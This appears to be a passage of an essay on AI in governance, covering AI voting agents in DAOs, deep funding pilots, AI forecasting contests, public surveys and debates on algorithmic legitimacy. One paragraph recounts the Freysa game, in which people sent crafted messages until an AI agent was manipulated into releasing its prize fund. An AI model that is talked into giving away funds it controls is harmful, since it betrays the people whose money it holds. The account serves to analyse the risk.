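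Higher turnout would also make takeovers more expensive. In mid-2024 a large holder known as Humpy bought enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal that sent part of its reserves to a vault under Humpy's control. If AI agents had voted against the proposal on behalf of every member who ignored it, Humpy would have needed many more tokens. On Uniswap, full turnout would have raised the share of circulating tokens needed to win a vote from about 15% to about 50%, though somebody rich enough could still buy that many.

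Agents also wouldn't stop insiders from using what they know. Cong and colleagues found that people who managed proposals beat the market by 9.5% when they traded on inside information. A DAO would have to change its voting rule to reduce the power of wealth itself, but giving each account one vote would encourage people to open thousands of accounts. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), AI can help detect such accounts and can flag proposals whose code doesn't match their description.

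### Agents voting on past proposals

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) calls this the most systematic evaluation so far. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model by current standards. It used each proposal's text, the members' discussion, similar past votes and market data to choose the option it predicted would do most for the DAO's long-term growth. Its choice matched the real outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

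Most of these votes were easy to predict. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, so a program that backed whichever option was ahead would almost always have been right. The agent could see the running tally, but it still matched 91.7% of outcomes without it. Close votes are the ones in which a few thousand agents could change the result. On the 156 proposals where the winning option got no more than 60% of the voting power, the agent matched the outcome only 54% of the time.

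In the close votes, the agent agreed with 67% of individual voters on average, but those voters held only 45% of the voting power. Agents like this might therefore side with small holders against large ones, although 156 proposals are too few to be sure, and a newer model could behave differently.

Agreement with the outcome is also the wrong standard for a personal agent, because a member who usually disagrees with the majority needs an agent that usually votes against it. Capponi and colleagues told their agent to pursue the organisation's growth, not any member's wishes, so their results provide little evidence about whether an agent can represent one person. They also found that, in yes-or-no votes, token prices rose after about 46% of the changes the agent supported and about 46% of those the members supported. The two figures could hardly have differed, because the agent and the members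 supported almost the same proposals.

### Agents with real votes and money

Some projects have gone beyond simulations. In the UOMI Network, agents vote for token holders according to rules set in advance. Rettig (2025), in *H-AI-L to the Chief*, announced that his team was building an "AI President" to govern NEAR so that people could focus on other things. House of Stake's *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* described work on AI delegates whose behaviour members could verify, and a joint study of whether such delegates would reduce voter fatigue and improve representation, but it reported no results. House of Stake's plan for April to December 2026 covers budgets, faster proposals and the role of human delegates, but not AI delegates.

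A game called Freysa showed that an AI in charge of money can be manipulated into giving it away. In November 2024, its creators put an AI agent in control of a prize fund and let people pay to send it messages. Anyone who could persuade the agent to release the fund would win it. Willison's *29th November 2024* (2024) reports that 195 people sent 482 messages before one of them won about $45,000. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) attributes the loss to a message that exploited the agent's functions.

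Freysa's creators wanted people to attack it, and the best current models are much harder to fool. But a DAO would share some of the game's weaknesses. Anyone could inspect Freysa's instructions and code, just as members of a DAO expect to see its rules. By the end, a message cost $444, so another attempt was worth the money if it had about a 1% chance of success. If a DAO with $45 million in its treasury charged the same for each proposal, it would attract attackers even if their chance of success was only one in 100,000. It could deter them by charging more or by requiring people to approve large payments.

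### The deep funding pilots

Distilled human judgement has been tried more extensively in deep funding, which aims to divide money among the open-source software projects on which Ethereum depends. Buterin provided a $200,000 prize pool for the first experiment. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors compared pairs of projects 611 times (kronosapiens, 2025, *deepfunding jury analysis*).

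When two jurors compared the same pair of major Ethereum projects, they chose the same one 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. They agreed 89% of the time on the more varied software that those projects use. If every pair has a right answer and jurors make independent mistakes, these rates imply that a juror is right about 75% of the time on the major projects and 94% on the software they use. The figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, so the true agreement rate for the major projects could be close to chance. Spending longer on a comparison did not seem to improve the jurors' decisions.

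Live Bitcoin News' *vitalik backs gitcoin deep funding after gg23 challenge win* describes a later contest in which data scientists had 36 hours to predict how $1.5 million in grants would be divided. They submitted 11 valid models for $10,000 in prizes, and David Gasquez won with an error score of 0.016. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how a simple guess, such as equal shares, would have scored.

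In late 2025 the organisers ran a trial with 45 software projects and about 700 expert comparisons. Developers entered 30 models, and the organisers used the winner's weights to divide the funds. Traders also bet over $10,000 on what the experts would say. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that, of the ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. This suggests that some models predicted the experts better than the market's starting prices did, but it doesn't show that any of them came close to the experts' answers.

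The next round was the first with a large sum at stake. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, set aside $350,000 for 98 projects and the software they use. By the time of the organisers' update, about 50 jurors had made some 500 judgments, and traders had bet only $1,500. About 200 of the judgments compared the 98 projects with one another, covering at most about 4% of the 4,753 possible pairs.

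The scheme can reward models for predicting jurors' habits instead of judging software. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas noted that the jurors' app contained suggested weights. He expected most jurors to change only a few of them, so he built his model largely around the suggestions. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta had argued in *Deep Funding* that a market could filter out jurors' biases as long as traders did not know about them, but Anas had a good idea of one bias in advance.

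The pilot also gave AI more authority than its slogan about humans at the steering wheel suggests. The winning model from the trial chose 80 of 201 new applicants and rejected the other 121, which is close to a final decision on the scale of authority. People then removed some of the 80. People kept a lot of power elsewhere. A committee of three, all of whom helped to run the round, decided which judgments would count. The organisers also added their own project to the list of recipients, which they disclosed, and asked for advice on improving the committee's design.

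The money was due to be paid only after Gitcoin's following round. Gasquez objects in *Deep Funding* that the scheme has no process for testing whether the final weights are good, so payment alone would not show that it had worked. One test would be to ask a new jury to compare deep funding's division of the money with a committee's, without showing the jury any weights.

### AI in forecasting contests

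Futarchy needs traders who can forecast well and cheaply, and AI can now do both. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, which ended in September 2026. No AI had won it before. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a test that compares AI with the best human forecasters.

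Metaculus also compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so this was effectively a tie. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points, so adding more bots to a futarchy's markets would not necessarily improve its prices.

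The questions in these contests are mostly about what will happen, whereas a government needs to know what would happen if it made a particular choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago, and that experts believe it is still behind the best people. Separating cause from coincidence is harder still. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing this with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real city. Long-term forecasts are also largely untested, but governments need them for decisions such as building a bridge that may stand for a century.

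If AI trades better than people, it may also concentrate influence over the markets. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the co-founder of one forecasting company says he expects AI to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for people without expensive tools. Under futarchy, a few such companies could set the prices that decide policy. Competition would limit this only if the companies' models did not make the same mistakes, because a company that pushed a price away from its honest forecast would then lose money to its rivals.

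Even a perfect forecaster could not choose a city's goals. Suppose it correctly predicts that a bridge would save 20,000 commuters ten minutes a day and that a hospital ward at the same cost would save four lives a year. The city can check both predictions later, but no outcome will show how many minutes are worth a life. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than making them.

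### From a DAO to a state

Members of a DAO can usually leave. In 2021 ConstitutionDAO raised over $40 million within days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution, lost the auction, refunded its contributors and dissolved. A city can't dissolve and refund its citizens in this way. Because members can leave, a DAO can reasonably try voting agents that would be too risky for a government, although its tokens may lose most of their value before anyone can sell.

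Low turnout is also harder to interpret when members can leave. A member who dislikes a decision can sell their tokens instead of voting, and many holders may have bought tokens only as an investment. An agent that voted on behalf of these investors would raise participation without representing any real opinion. Citizens have more reason to want a say, because they have to live with the result.

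DAOs are also small, and they can't coerce anyone. House of Stake has only 425 accounts, and one person may own several of them. If their agents shared a fault, members could lose their tokens, but not their homes, pensions or liberty. A successful trial would therefore be weak evidence that AI should govern a state. A trial that failed because someone manipulated the agents into giving away a DAO's treasury would be more informative, because attackers could try the same methods on a government's agents and would have far more to gain.

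## What the public says about AI in government

In recent surveys, people object far more to AI that makes political decisions than to AI that helps humans make them.

### Helping politicians or replacing them

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked people in the UK and Japan about both roles in November 2024. Respondents rated each from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). The average ratings were:

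| Use of AI | UK (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Almost half of the British respondents gave even assistance the lowest rating, and nearly four in five gave that rating to replacement. The word "robots" may have made replacement sound more alarming. The researchers also left out a quarter of the British sample, mostly people who skipped a question or answered "Don't know", whose views may be less settled. British graduates were keener than non-graduates on assistance but less keen on replacement, so a general attitude to technology does not fully explain opinions about the two roles. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), a later article by Pickering and colleagues, found that people in both countries were fairly open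 to AI for routine office work, but less so for complex or discretionary decisions.

An older and more famous poll seems to contradict this. In 2021 IE University in Spain announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace national members of parliament (MPs) with robots. Its researchers had asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of MPs and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. According to NBC Washington, 51% of Europeans and about 75% of people in China were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports majorities against the idea in the UK (69%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%).

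The question combined two proposals, so someone who thought parliament was too large could say yes without thinking highly of AI. According to Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?*, it also said that the AI would use people's data to maximise their interests, which a sceptic would doubt. Two years earlier, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported that only one in four Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The two questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed.

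A later IE University survey included a question about something closer to a personal governance agent, an AI app that votes on a person's behalf. Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational "AI divide"* says 34% of young Europeans would trust such an app. By comparison, 79% of Europeans were comfortable with AI helping people find jobs, and 77% supported using it to manage city traffic.

### Better decisions, but not for us

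The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help to steer AI, runs a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. About half (49.7%) wanted to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues.

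The number of people who thought AI could make better decisions was about ten times the number who wanted it to make them. Accuracy does not seem to be their main concern. Even when asked to assume AI was more accurate than people, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many participants evidently share Amodei's view that good results would not be enough.

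Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so the answers also reflect a wish to decide for oneself. Expressing that wish in a survey takes no effort, but a participant who had to read a thousand proposals a year might soon feel differently, as many DAO members have. The survey also found limited support for using AI to reduce that effort, with 26.6% willing to let it represent their arguments and 9.5% comfortable sending it to a meeting in their place. While 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a decision if an AI sent them a report on how it would affect their household, people often don't follow through on such intentions.

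The Global Dialogues participants were not typical of their countries. The organisers recruited them online, and 67% were under 35. In both the UK and Japan, younger people were more willing to let AI replace politicians, so the results probably overstate support for this.

Reports of earlier rounds have also confused two results. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* says that 58% of participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. On a separate question, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions than government representatives. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37% for that question in its summary of 2025, but the organisation's annual review, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58%, probably by mistake. Support for the idea rose slightly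 in each of three rounds between March and August 2025, according to *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. The 36.6% in the ninth round suggests that the rise did not continue.

### Changing who decides

Researchers can find out what drives these opinions by randomly varying one feature of a decision and comparing people's reactions. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) compared reactions in Germany to decisions made by people, by AI, and by the two together. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, reports that people consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers.

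Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, looked at how people react to the risks as well as the benefits. They had 1,198 people in the UK read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions had officials doing the work as they do now, and others had AI doing it with clear benefits. The rest added a warning to those benefits. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt that people were losing control over government decisions:

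| Description | Average feeling of lost control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | about 4.5 |
| The same, but government comes to depend on AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to understand | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, even though people felt less in control. Reading any of the warnings lowered trust below the level for officials, and about two-thirds of those who read one wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible "failure by success", in which a government wins support with faster services, uses AI more widely as a result, and then loses that support as citizens learn what they have given up.

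The experiment can't show how much of this reaction is specific to AI. No participants read a warning about human officials whose decisions were hard to understand or challenge, which might have been just as damaging. Participants also read about the benefits and the risks within minutes of each other, whereas outside the experiment people might spend years getting used to a convenient service before hearing about its drawbacks.

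Specific assurances seem to reassure people more than general ones. Pickering and colleagues cite a British experiment by Horvath and others in which people were more supportive of AI services that were accurate, transparent and open to appeal, and less supportive when private companies were involved. A Belgian experiment in the 2025 review found that general information about ethical AI did little to increase people's trust. A city would probably gain more from offering a real right of appeal than from publishing a set of principles.

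### Winning and losing

People may react differently when a decision affects their own money. *Ruled by robots* (2024) studied decisions about redistributing earnings, where what counts as fair depends on a person's ideals. More than 60% of the 200-plus participants in the UK and Germany chose an AI over a person to decide, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*. But they rated the AI's decisions as less fair and less satisfying than a person's. So a government that won a referendum on using AI could still face resentment over what the AI decided.

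People can care more about the outcome of a decision than about who made it. In an experiment on allocating course topics to university students, how fair students rated the allocation depended strongly on whether they liked the result, but not on whether a person or an AI made it. Another experiment gave more than 1,500 American online workers either a human employer or an algorithm that hired them and assigned their tasks, sometimes against their preferences. Having an algorithm as a boss did not change their support for AI in public policy.

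These results suggest that people would not reject an unwelcome decision merely because it came from AI. But a disappointing course topic is a small loss, and someone who loses a pension has a stronger reason to demand an explanation. Researchers can't ethically take away people's pensions to study their reactions. The benefit scandals are better evidence of what happens after a serious loss, though those decisions were wrong as well as unwelcome.

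### Trust in AI or distrust of politicians?

A person may support AI in government because they think highly of AI or because they think badly of the people it would replace. To separate these two reasons, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel asked roughly 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether AI should set the US Federal Reserve's base interest rate. The researchers could truthfully link Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Fed, to either party because Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed him and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him.

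The paper *Ad Machina* reports that support for AI was higher when respondents learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. The proposed AI was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from how people saw the human alternative. Among people who changed their view of Powell's party because of this information, support for AI rose by over 45%. This shows that distrust of an opponent can increase support for AI, but not how much of the total support comes from distrust. Setting interest rates is also a technical job that elected politicians already leave to specialists.

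In the British and Japanese surveys, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of AI that helps MPs. In Japan, they were also more supportive of replacing politicians with AI, while in the UK trust made no clear difference to that question. Pickering and colleagues also cite research by König, who found that people with populist views tended to be sceptical of AI in politics.

These findings are compatible, because a Republican who dislikes a Democratic appointee may see AI as a neutral substitute, while someone who distrusts the whole state may expect the state to control the AI too. The Global Dialogues suggest a similar worry about companies, since 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. People may trust a chatbot less once they think about who can change it.

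The order of the questions could affect a poll's results. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. People who first thought about AI became more critical of human decision-makers, and those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters worried less about discrimination by AI. A pollster who asked about corrupt politicians before AI might therefore find more support for AI than one who asked about AI first.

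### Acceptance is not legitimacy

Surveys of legitimacy measure whether people believe that someone has the right to make a decision, while political philosophers ask whether that person actually has it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often call them illegitimate without drawing on the philosophy behind the word. The difference matters if, say, 95% of a town's residents are happy with software that pays benefits quickly, while the other 5% lose their benefits for reasons nobody can identify. The software's popularity gives the people who lost their benefits no reason to accept its decisions.

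The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, explains why such a system could lack legitimacy even if it were accurate. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part. His argument has three steps:

1. A legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.
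3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks results matter too, and he does not want governments to abandon algorithms, which can help an understaffed tax office find evaders and may be less prejudiced than officials. But he believes good results can't fully make up for a procedure people can't follow. In his view, taxpayers must be able to examine and dispute the factors a program uses to pick out likely evaders. Telling them only that the program does this would not be enough, though they don't need to understand every line of code.

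This objection would apply even to the benevolent guardian that some people would accept as a ruler. Having people review the AI's decisions doesn't easily answer it either. Danaher argues that if a system is too complex for anyone to understand, the reviewers can't judge it. If only specialists can understand it, everyone else has to trust their judgment, and power passes to the specialists.

One reply is that citizens already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Few people could check the model a central bank uses to set interest rates, and a judge may not know what swayed a verdict. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence that human decisions are often opaque, and argues that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. It concludes that in some respects AI is little worse than people, or even better.

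Danaher anticipates this reply. He accepts that people already defer to experts, but he sees this as a compromise that society should escape if it can, and he fears that algorithms will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. Another reason for a double standard is that a widely used program tends to repeat the same error in every case.

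The argument from opacity is considerably weakened by the fact that, if opacity alone made decisions illegitimate, much of modern government would be illegitimate already. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity matters because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the duties that rulers owe them. He doubts that an algorithm can owe anyone such duties, so he thinks critics need a different reason for calling its rule illegitimate. But officials who use an algorithm keep their own duties. A minister who can't explain why a program refused a claim has failed the claimant, even if the program itself has no duties. On this view, the stronger objection is to decisions that citizens can't effectively challenge, and governments can address this by requiring an official to reconsider a disputed case from the beginning.

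Language models complicate the demand for explanations because they can write fluent reasons for any decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) asks whether it is legal and moral for officials to let AI make justification so easy. If a model refuses a permit, citing traffic, the applicant can dispute that claim. But the model may have refused for some other reason, and if the applicant wins the argument, it might just write a different justification. Reasons are more useful if an official is responsible for them and must grant the permit when they turn out to be wrong.

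Danaher also considered giving people AI assistants of their own, an idea close to Buterin's personal governance agents. He doubted that this would keep citizens in charge, because most would need someone else to build their assistant, and governments and companies would have far more data. Another reason for doubt came from chess, where teams of people and computers then played better than either alone. Top players could make poor partners because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer, which suggested to him that success required deferring to it.
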